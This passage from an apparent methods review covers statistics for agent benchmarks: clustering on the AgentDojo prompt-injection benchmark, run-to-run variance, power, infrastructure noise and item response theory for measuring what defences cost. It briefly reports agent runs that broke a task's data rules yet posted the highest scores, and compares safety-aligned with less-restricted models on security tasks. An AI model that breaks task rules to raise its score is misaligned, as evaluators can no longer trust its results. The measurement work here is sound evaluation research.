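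Miller compared the two formulas on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Solving the design effect formula for the correlation within clusters gives roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

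Even researchers who study run-to-run variance can mistakenly count runs as tasks. The standard error that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend treats all runs as independent. For 50 questions with 64 runs each, a success rate of 73% and a correlation of 0.66 between runs of the same question, their formula gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Clustering the runs by question raises it to about 5.1 points.

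When two agents attempt the same cases, the formula and r both apply to the differences between their scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines the correlation this way for paired experiments. If a user task is too hard for both agents, their scores on it are strongly correlated, but the differences are all zero. A correction based on the raw scores could therefore widen the interval when pairing should narrow it, as *Who Gets Named* points out for comparisons between models. But the filter that blocks bills makes the agent fail the same user task under every attacker goal, so in that case the differences are strongly correlated too.

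Clustering sometimes makes little difference. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) used 947 paired cases to measure how much skills, or packaged instructions, improve agents' work. Resampling by skill gave an interval of 0.190 to 0.235 for the average improvement, consistent with the interval that ignored clustering.

### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap can handle clusters if each draw takes a whole user task with all its cases. For AgentDojo, this means drawing 97 times at random from the 97 user tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result from their cases. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual cases instead would break up the clusters and make the intervals too narrow. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests the unnecessary actions a defence would allow, generates many test questions from each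 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and resamples the tasks, not the questions.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, applies the method to defences. It resamples 90 cases and keeps all versions of each case together. It uses the same draws for every defence, so each draw gives a paired difference between a defended and an undefended agent.

The right cluster depends on both how the benchmark is built and what the experiment changes. Karamchandani and colleagues renamed tools, and they grouped cases at the level where they applied the renaming. Their interval for the change in AgentDojo's attack success rate ran from −3.65 to +2.51 points.

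Resampling user tasks still treats the attacker goals as fixed. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024), a paper on econometric theory, finds two-way clustering justified when the sampling is clustered in both directions. AgentDojo's user tasks are a sample of what people might ask for, and its attacker goals are a sample of what attackers might try. A claim about new requests and new goals therefore needs to account for clustering by both user task and attacker goal, while a claim about new requests facing the same 27 goals only needs to account for clustering by user task.

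The usual two-way formula calculates the variance once with user tasks as clusters and once with goals as clusters, adds the two, and subtracts the ordinary variance, which both include. Clustering by goal can add a lot of variance because each goal has about 23 cases. If the correlation between cases that share a user task is 0.5, adding a correlation of only 0.1 between cases that share a goal raises the design effect from 3.75 to about 6 and leaves about 105 effective cases.

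The pigeonhole bootstrap handles crossed designs, and *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that it works in large samples. It draws user tasks and goals separately. If a draw includes a user task twice and a goal three times, the case that combines them counts six times. For AgentDojo, the draws would take place within each suite, because the benchmark never pairs goals from one suite with user tasks from another.

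Both methods are less reliable with few clusters. The usual confidence intervals assume that averages follow a normal distribution, but averages of two-way clustered data do not always do so. Chiang and Sasaki (2023) prove in *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors* that, under mild conditions, these averages are approximately normal in large samples. However, each AgentDojo suite had only five to nine goals in 2024.

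The safety half of a trade-off claim often still holds after these adjustments. In the original tests, one defence reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate from 47.7% to 7.5%. Even with 105 effective cases and no benefit from pairing, the margin of error on that 40-point drop is about 11 points.

### Why four suites are too few to act as clusters

Tasks in the same suite also share tools, dummy data and a style of request, so in principle the suite should be the cluster. But four clusters are too few for a significance test. A sign-flip test calculates how often the result would be at least as large if each cluster's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Four suites allow only 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Even a defence that did harm in every suite could not produce a significant result.

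The bootstrap does no better, because nearly a third of its draws of four suites would leave out Slack, and the same share would leave out Banking. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning space missions, lists all 3,125 possible draws of its five cases per category and still calls the resulting intervals a limited summary.

Researchers remain cautious with somewhat larger numbers of clusters. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of messages between agents, advises care with intervals based on 12 clusters and adds exact sign-flip tests. *WorkWorlds* (2026) has eight office tasks, each with several scoring criteria. It estimates the average difference between conditions with a method that avoids estimating the variance between tasks from only eight tasks.

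The practical solution for AgentDojo is to resample within the four suites, report each suite separately and limit the claim to these environments. A paper should also state which kind of dependence its intervals leave out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* does this for 15,960 attack runs built from 266 pairs of tasks. It clusters its intervals by task and notes that they do not cover dependence between tasks in the same scenario.

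### Safety-aligned and less-restricted models as security agents

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, May 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The study compared four stock safety-aligned models with less-restricted derivatives of those models. The agents analysed vulnerabilities in small programs inside a sandbox, and automatic checks decided whether they succeeded. There were 30 tasks, six in each of five classes: finding a vulnerability, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that it could be triggered, verifying a fix and writing a report.

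Each agent attempted every task five times, so each condition had 150 runs. Gemma 4 31B, the larger of two Gemma models, was also run with two more prompts, bringing the total to 1,500 security traces. Another 800 traces, from ordinary coding tasks, serve as controls.

In the main result, the stock Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7% of security runs and its less-restricted derivative in 14.0%. David and Gervais tested this difference twice, first by pairing individual runs and then by averaging the differences within each task and applying a sign-flip test. The table adds the run-level p-value for the coding control and the number of tasks that differ, both calculated from the published results.

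| Comparison | Tasks | Aligned successes | Less-restricted successes | p-value by run | Tasks that differ | p-value by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, security | 30 | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | 0.00001 | 8 or 9 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 26B, security | 30 | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 | 0.00003 | 6 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 4 31B, standard coding | 8 | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 0.00006 | 3 | 0.25 |

We can work out how many tasks differed from the p-values, because a task with no difference does not affect a sign-flip test. If k tasks differ, all in the same direction, the p-value is 2/2^k, as in the exact McNemar test. The 26B model's p-value of 0.0315 is almost exactly 2/2^6, so its 16 successes came from six tasks. The coding control's p-value of 0.25 is 2/2^3, so its 15 successes came from three tasks. Each task was run five times, so the derivative solved those three tasks on every run and never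 solved the other five.

For the 31B security result, the reported 0.0236 is possible only if the derivative solved seven or eight different tasks and the aligned model's one success was on a task the derivative never solved.

A significant result therefore requires at least six tasks on which the two models' outcomes differ. The coding control has fewer than that, despite its 15 successes to none. The Llama 3.1 8B pair also has too few, because the aligned model succeeded in 5 of 150 security runs and the derivative in none, so their outcomes differ on at most five tasks.

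For Gemma 4 31B, the gap of 13.3 points is still above zero when the runs are grouped by task, but with much less certainty. Every pattern of successes that fits the published figures gives a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 between the differences within a task. The 150 pairs of runs therefore provide only as much information as 41 to 51 independent pairs. The margin of error grows from about 6 points to between 10 and 12, so the true gap could be as small as 2 or 3 points.

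Correcting for multiple comparisons weakens the result further. If Holm's correction covers only the two Gemma pairs, both pass, the first only narrowly (p = 0.0236 against a threshold of 0.025). If it covers all four model pairs, the strictest threshold is 0.0125 and neither Gemma pair passes. David and Gervais did not pool the model pairs because they differ in too many ways.

#### The floor effect

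No Gemma model solved any of the 12 tasks that required proving a trigger or verifying a fix, under any condition. The whole difference in success therefore came from the other 18 of the 30 tasks.

An aligned model that succeeds in 0.7% of runs can hardly score lower, so this benchmark also could not measure how much a further defence would reduce its capability. A score of zero does not prove that an agent is incapable. The aligned 26B model succeeded in none of its 150 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate would be 2.0%. If the 30 tasks are treated as the independent units instead, the limit is 9.5%.

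A graded score avoids part of the problem. David and Gervais also gave each run up to five points for evidence, such as reading the right file and naming the right function. The aligned 31B model averaged 3.27 points and its derivative 3.91, with a task-level p-value of 0.002. On the eight coding tasks, the p-value was 0.25 for the success rate and 0.016 for the graded score. One aligned run read the correct file and wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function, and the success rate counts that run as a complete failure. But the graded score relies on matching words, so a higher score does not mean that the work was usable.

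#### What the control traces add

The controls test whether the gap is related to security. On 12 ordinary coding tasks, the aligned 31B model succeeded in none of its 60 runs and its derivative succeeded in 24. The aligned 26B model also succeeded in none, and its derivative succeeded in 31. These gaps of 40 and 52 points are far larger than the gaps of 13 and 11 points on security tasks. Since no task has more than five runs, the 26B derivative's 31 successes must come from at least seven tasks, so the task-level p-value for that pair is at most 0.016.

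David and Gervais required that the coding controls show no comparable gap before they attributed a gap to safety alignment. Both Gemma pairs failed that condition. The derivatives may differ from the stock models in more than their readiness to refuse, and the test setup may suit them better. On ten of the security tasks, changing how the test program handled malformed tool calls raised the 31B derivative's successes from 5 to 10 out of 50, while the aligned model stayed at zero.

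The difference is in the opposite direction in the other two model families. The aligned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded in 8 security runs and its derivative in 3, which is not a significant difference even when every run is counted separately. The Llama derivative mostly failed to use the tools correctly.

A trade-off claim also requires a safety gain, and the Gemma 4 31B pair shows none. Neither version refused a task or took an unsafe action in any of its security runs. When told that the work was authorised, the aligned model still succeeded in none of 150 runs.

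## What repeated and replayed evaluations show about adding tasks or runs

Researchers who need a more precise comparison can add tasks or rerun the ones they have. The better choice depends partly on how much an agent's results vary between runs. Several teams have measured this variation by running agents on the same tasks many times, without attacks.

### Ten runs on the same 500 tasks

In the SWE-bench Verified experiment described earlier, Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations, combining three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each configuration ten times on 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories, the step-by-step records of single attempts. The standard deviation between runs of one configuration ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. They also cite a separate project with a median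 of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two identical runs disagree on about 22% of the tasks, if chance affects each task independently. The total score varies much less because most of these disagreements cancel out. The discordant share of 0.2 in the earlier planning examples could therefore come entirely from chance. DeepSWE-preview, given five attempts per task with one of the scaffolds, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks.

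At temperature 0, the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold even rose, from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change which word a model produces next. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate with that scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 to reduce noise may end up testing a weaker agent without reducing it.

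Runs usually diverge early. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold typically first differed at the fifth token (a word or part of a word), or at the 56th at temperature 0. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about where to find some code. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a small difference in wording can lead to a different solution.

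*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found similar behaviour with simulated email, calendar and contact tools, which are closer to AgentDojo's. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times. The tools always gave the same output for the same input, so differences between runs had to come from the models. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. However, even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, which left few later steps where runs could diverge.

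Yagubyan found that when a model used nearly the same sequence of tools each time, it was correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Variation in the details of a tool call, such as the wording of a search, had no significant link to success.

### What nine runs can detect

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent a comparison needs for 80% power. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference, each agent needs 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² runs. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed.

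| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

At the median, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, which is 9,000 attempts for two agents on 500 tasks. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per agent.

These numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks, because the standard deviation between runs does not reflect which tasks the benchmark includes. Suppose a filter always blocks 2% of the tasks, all of which the agent would otherwise solve, and affects no others, causing a 2-point loss. Nine runs per agent give 80% power to detect that loss on these 500 tasks. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the power is only about 56%, and unlimited runs would raise it only to about 89%.

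Rescaling the median standard deviation from 500 tasks to AgentDojo's 97 gives a rough estimate for that benchmark. The standard deviation grows by a factor of √(500/97), to about 3.4 points for one run and 4.8 points for the difference between two runs. Two runs of an identical agent would then differ by at least 6 points about a fifth of the time. This extrapolation across benchmarks assumes that office tasks are as unpredictable on average as software repairs. Using the lowest and highest standard deviations instead of the median would give 2.2 and 5.8 points for the difference.

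Detecting a 2-point difference on 97 tasks would take about 46 runs per agent instead of nine. The total number of attempts stays the same, because run-to-run noise in the average depends on the number of attempts, not on how they are divided among similarly unpredictable tasks.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated only one task. An agent had to improve the code that trains a program to predict whether a US flight will leave late. They scored each result on a million flights that the agents never saw, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

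The project's 584 runs included a central experiment that combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times. The standard deviation between runs of one agent was typically 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest agent averages. When two scaffolds using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the largest difference between scaffolds would take 39 runs per scaffold on one model and 113 on the other.

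A planned switch to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, which was more than seven times the standard error with about 150 usable runs of each model. If each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

A developer who needs only one good result can get it from a few runs. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, typically raised the score by 0.0081. A researcher who wants to say which agent is better still needs dozens of runs.

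Ten of the 312 runs in the central experiment were rejected for breaking the task's rules about data, and they included the seven highest scores. If a benchmark counts such runs as successes, a defence that stops an agent from breaking rules will appear to reduce the agent's capability.

Then Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from a later year. The programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code, and the larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 standard deviations. More runs scored on the original flights would have measured the original advantage more precisely, but they could not have shown how much of it would remain on new data.

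### How much of the variation comes from tasks

For repeated runs, the intraclass correlation introduced earlier is the share of the variance in single attempts that comes from differences between tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured it with 64 attempts per question on two benchmarks. GAIA's validation set has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty that require reasoning and tool use. FRAMES tests whether an agent can find and combine information from several documents, and the experiment used 50 of its questions. All the agents in the table could search the web. The last two columns are calculated from the published variances.

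| Questions | Model | Success rate | Intraclass correlation | Two identical runs disagree on | Standard deviation of one run on 97 such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% | 2.8 points |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% | 2.4 points |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% | 2.5 points |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% | 2.6 points |
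| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% | 2.1 points |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% | 3.1 points |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% | 3.0 points |

The standard deviations for 97 tasks are between 2.1 and 3.1 points, a little below the 3.4 points extrapolated from SWE-bench. Noise seems to be similar across three benchmarks with quite different tasks, which makes the extrapolation to AgentDojo more plausible.

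GPT-4o has the lowest correlation in the table, 0.304 on level 3, even though its runs disagree least. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret this figure as a sign that single runs are essentially unreliable, but the correlation is low because GPT-4o fails nearly all of these questions. The questions therefore differ little from one another, and chance accounts for most of a small total variance. Anyone planning a comparison needs the run-to-run variance, which the correlation alone does not give. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting both.

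Estimating the correlation also takes many runs. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate was 0.428 with two attempts per question and fell to 0.304 with 64. An average over two attempts still contains a lot of chance variation, which the formula counts as a difference between questions. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts on levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on level 3. With only two or three runs per task, the formula overstates the share of variance that comes from tasks and makes repetition look less useful than it is.

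A high correlation for one agent does not mean that tasks dominate the uncertainty in a paired comparison, because difficulty that both agents share cancels out. The variation that remains is in the defence's effect, and measuring it requires repeated runs of both agents.

### Variation caused by computing infrastructure

Computing infrastructure has a large effect on the results of some benchmarks. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, limits the time, memory and processing power for each task. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an account of experiments at Anthropic, reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least resources (p < 0.01).

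One reason is that strict limits can end an attempt that would have succeeded. According to ZenML, Anthropic's test system treated the resources listed for each task as both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit, so an agent that briefly needed more memory could fail the task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the time and memory limits raised success rates by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the limits but succeeded reliably without them.

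Slow model servers also used up the agents' time, as did running several tasks at once over a shared network connection. Such delays could affect the results for some defences. For example, a filter that calls a second model after every tool use slows the agent down, so the agent may run out of time even if the filter never makes a mistake. The loss would be real under that time limit, but it could shrink or disappear on a faster server.

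Researchers also have to decide how to count attempts that break down. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analysed Terminal-Bench data in which roughly 27% of the original trials had infrastructure failures, such as crashed sandboxes and provider interruptions. It excluded those trials but kept attempts that ran out of time, 11.8% of which passed because the agent had already done enough. Mustahsan and colleagues counted both timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers. If a defence makes breakdowns more common, excluding them understates how much it reduces capability, but counting them may attribute server problems to the defence.

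For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers reset its limits by running tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are model refusals or outputs that exceed the length limit.

AgentDojo's simulated inboxes and bank accounts need far less computing power than building software, so these effects are probably smaller there. Slow or unreliable model servers can still affect any agent. Running the defended and undefended agents at the same time, on the same machines, prevents a temporary problem from affecting only one of them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their larger and smaller models a day apart, so they could not completely rule out a change at the provider, although scores did not drift during the larger model's runs.

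### How much of a finished benchmark was needed

A replay uses the results of a finished benchmark to work out what a researcher would have concluded from only some of the tasks. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed public results from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps; tau-bench, where they help simulated customers; and two versions of SWE-bench.

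For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the tasks in hundreds or thousands of different orders. At each stage, a statistical rule either reached a conclusion about whether one agent was better by a chosen margin or left the comparison unresolved. A given share of the tasks was enough if it met three conditions:

- The rule reached the wrong conclusion in at most 5% of cases in each direction.
- At most 5% of cases reached a conclusion before the tasks covered every required group, such as each software repository, roughly in proportion to its size.
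- At most 25% of comparisons remained unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Share needed for any gap | Share needed for a gap above 5 points | Share needed for a gap above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

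AppWorld's 15% is only 88 tasks, and about a fifth of comparisons remained unresolved even though the gap was more than 10 points in 108 of the 153 pairs of agents. A defended agent and its undefended version usually share a model and most of their code, so the gap between them will often be much smaller, and a benchmark the size of AgentDojo may not be large enough to detect it.

Agent pairs were closer on SWE-bench Lite, where 77 of 276 pairs (28%) differed by 5 points or less. When the goal was only to identify the better agent, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved after 95% of the tasks. The rule treats the tasks seen so far as a sample from a larger population, so a small gap can remain uncertain even when few tasks are left.

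The 90% for SWE-bench Verified probably has a different cause. The requirement to cover every repository in proportion seems to have prevented most conclusions. With 124 tasks (25%), the rule left 94% of comparisons unresolved, although most pairs differed by more than 10 points and a sample that size should have settled many of them. On SWE-bench Lite, relaxing the requirement by one task per repository made 75% of the tasks sufficient. These percentages therefore depend on the rule as well as the benchmark.

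Choosing the cheapest tasks first was a bad way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest 25% of tasks cost 11.5% as much as the full benchmark but did not cover the required areas of work. A forced decision based on these tasks missed four of the five gaps larger than 5 points.

Huang's replay keeps every recorded result fixed, so it cannot show whether running the agents again would have changed the verdict. Huang points out that it also does not estimate performance on future tasks. The owner of a finished benchmark could use the replay to find out how many tasks they could have skipped, but someone planning a study of a new defence has no finished record to compare with.

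Srinivasan and Menzies estimated that with 48 SWE-bench tasks, the true gap between agents must be 20.7 points to be distinguished from chance with 80% power. This corresponds to a discordant share of about 0.28. If the same share held for all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the detectable gap would fall to about 6.6 points, roughly a third of the gap for 48 tasks.

The leading run on those 48 tasks cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the test could not establish that the leader was better. The data did not show that the two were equivalent either. Only 4.8% of all pairs had 90% confidence intervals for the score difference entirely within 10 points of zero.

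Choosing a good agent takes much less evidence than measuring the difference between agents. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed a method that tests every agent a little, drops the worse half and spends the remaining budget on the rest. For about $354, compared with $5,400 to test every agent on every task, the method could usually find an affordable agent that the full data could not distinguish from the best one. But even with a quarter of the full budget, it picked the highest-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time. Their data included only four groups of repeated configurations, so they provide little evidence about run-to-run variance.

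### A study that recommends tasks over repeats

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) appears to contradict the advice to run agents many times. The experiment tested whether coding agents do better when they receive a file describing the software project. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, with three repeats of each task under each of three conditions: no file, the full file in every prompt, and a set of pages the agent could consult when it chose.

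Success rates differed little between conditions. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the file and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex's rate ranged from 58.8% without the file to 52.9% with the optional pages. Khatri then simulated the experiment to estimate its statistical power and concluded that detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks, and that adding repeats "barely helps".

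The reported numbers do not support the second conclusion. In the simulation with 17 tasks, increasing the repeats from three to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, still below 80%.

The figures also conflict with Khatri's explanation that variation between tasks dominates. With three repeats, the simulated study detected a 30-point effect 57% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 14 points. If all of that came from run-to-run variance, ten repeats would reduce it to 7.7 points and give about 50% power for a 15-point effect. Any variation between tasks would make the improvement smaller. The reported power was higher, at 58%, so nearly all the uncertainty in this simulation must come from runs. The normal approximation is rough with only 17 tasks, but the calculation is still clear evidence against tasks as the main source of uncertainty.

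One possible reason is that the simulation gave every task a similar true effect. A real context file might help with only a few tasks, and repeated runs would then be less useful.

Even so, adding tasks is sound advice for the question Khatri wanted to answer. Ten repeats of 17 tasks take 170 runs per condition, and three repeats of 57 tasks take 171. The two designs would have the same power if run-to-run variance were the only source of uncertainty, but the 57-task design would have more power if the file's effect also varied between tasks. It would also include more kinds of work than 17 tasks from three Python projects.

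### Which question each recommendation answers

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend more runs and Khatri recommends more tasks, but these recommendations are compatible because they concern different questions. Bjarnason and colleagues want to know whether an agent's score on a fixed set of 500 tasks is repeatable, while Khatri's recommendation is for a developer who wants to know whether context files help with work outside the experiment.

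When the total number of runs is fixed and the claim is about tasks in general, adding tasks is at least as good as adding repeats. In Mustahsan and colleagues' example for a single agent, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with 10 tasks run 40 times each. The example assumes that the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, a higher ratio than any they measured. When variance between tasks is 30.4% of the total, the lowest share they measured, the reduction is still 61%.

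The same reasoning applies to the difference between two agents. The table gives the minimum detectable effect, in percentage points, for three ways to allocate 970 runs per agent. It assumes that the variance of a one-run difference is 0.2, as in the earlier planning examples.

| Design and claim | 80% of variance from tasks | 50% from tasks | 20% from tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970 tasks, 1 run each; similar tasks in general | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
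| 194 tasks, 5 runs each; similar tasks in general | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 97 tasks, 10 runs each; similar tasks in general | 11.5 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| 97 tasks, 10 runs each; those 97 tasks only | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The last two rows describe the same data. With ten runs of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, researchers could show that a defence causes a 4-point loss on those tasks, but they could not use the same results to reliably detect a 4-point loss on similar office tasks.

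The table treats a new task and a repeated run as requiring equal resources, but they rarely do. Someone has to write each new task and check that it can be solved. Khatri screened 84 candidate tasks to find four more that Codex solved only some of the time, and such tasks may be too easy or too hard for another agent. On six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, one agent had mixed results and the other did not. Repeating an existing benchmark takes only computing time and improves both kinds of estimate, so it makes sense once evaluators have used all the available tasks.

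Some repetition is also necessary to find out how reliable a score is, even if one run per task happens to give the right score. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a researcher who wants to run 880 tasks five times each but has the budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. The paper's method runs every task once and reruns 220 tasks, chosen at random before any results are known. If the two runs nearly always agree, the missing runs would probably have agreed too, so the confidence interval can be narrower.

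Cheng and colleagues tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from randomly chosen runs in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. A budget of 150 runs on AgentDojo would cover all 97 tasks once and 53 of them twice. The intervals describe one agent's score on the planned tasks and runs, so they do not cover new tasks. A trade-off claim would need intervals for the difference between two agents' scores.

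Repeats need not be spread evenly across tasks. Rerunning a task that an agent always solves adds no information, but a task it solves half the time adds noise that more runs would reduce. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a small pilot to predict which tasks are noisiest and gives them more of the remaining runs. This adapts Neyman allocation, a classical method that samples more heavily from the more variable parts of a population.

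Concentrating runs on unstable tasks can considerably reduce the margin of error. The agent in the earlier example has 28 unstable tasks out of 100 and solves each of those 28 half the time. Spreading 380 runs evenly across all 100 tasks gives a 95% margin of about 2.7 points for its score on those tasks. Running each stable task once and each unstable task 11 times reduces the margin to about 1.6 points, provided that every task still counts equally in the average.

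Nobody knows in advance which tasks are unstable, so finding them takes a pilot, which uses part of the budget. A comparison needs a pilot for both agents because a task can be stable for one and unstable for the other. For example, the undefended agent may pay a bill in every run while the defended agent pays it in only half, so a pilot of the undefended agent alone could lead researchers to give that task too few runs.

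## Modelling task difficulty with item response theory

A defence that makes an agent slightly worse will cause more failures on tasks the agent solves half the time than on tasks it nearly always solves. The reported loss therefore depends on how hard the benchmark's tasks are for that agent. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for this by placing agent ability and task difficulty on the same scale.

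### The Rasch model

The scale uses log-odds, measured in logits. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 80% is 1.39 and 95% is 2.94. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can subtract any amount from them without predicting a success rate below 0% or above 100%.

In the simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, the log-odds of success are the agent's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, b. The probability of success is then

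p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

which is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With an ability one logit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and with two logits, 88%. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so researchers usually fix the scale by setting the average ability to zero.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 11 agents that each attempted 250 tasks four times. The agents had to find and repair vulnerabilities that the researchers had planted in real software. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77% for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. Sixty-six tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the model predicts that this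 agent would solve each of them less than half the time.

The fitted abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their success rates. This always happens when every agent attempts every task equally often, because the Rasch model's estimate of an agent's ability then depends only on its total number of successes, and rises with it. The model therefore cannot reverse a comparison in which the defended and undefended agents attempted the same tasks.

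A single ability number also doesn't capture how consistent an agent is or which tasks it is better at. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar success rates, 67.1% and 64.2%, but Opus had mixed results across attempts on 66 tasks and Astra on 44. Opus solved 33 tasks at least once that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Chance explains some of these one-sided results, since an agent that solves a task half the time will fail four attempts in a row one time in 16. The rest probably come from tasks that suit one agent better than the other.

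### Discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination parameter, a, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, so the log-odds of success become a(θ − b). When an agent's ability equals the task's difficulty, its probability of success is 50%. Raising ability by one unit increases that probability to 88% if a is 2, but only to 62% if a is 0.5.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL model to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Within every benchmark, discrimination varied roughly tenfold across items, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption that all items discriminate equally.

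But discrimination is hard to estimate, even with that many models. When the researchers split the models in half and fitted each half separately, the 25 items of one benchmark that discriminated most in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. A study of one defence on a few models has far less data, so the Rasch form is the safer choice.

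In the same data, models that scored higher on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to score lower on harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. This trade-off is weak evidence about defences because the data compare different models instead of one model with and without a safety measure, and because answering a harmless question is much simpler than an agent's work.

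### Adding a defence to the model

For a trade-off claim, the model needs two more terms:

log-odds of success on task i = θ − bᵢ + D(β + ζᵢ)

Here D is 1 for the defended agent and 0 for the undefended one. The defence effect, β, is the change in log-odds on an average task, so it is negative if the defence causes a loss. The task-by-defence interaction, ζᵢ, is the extra change on task i.

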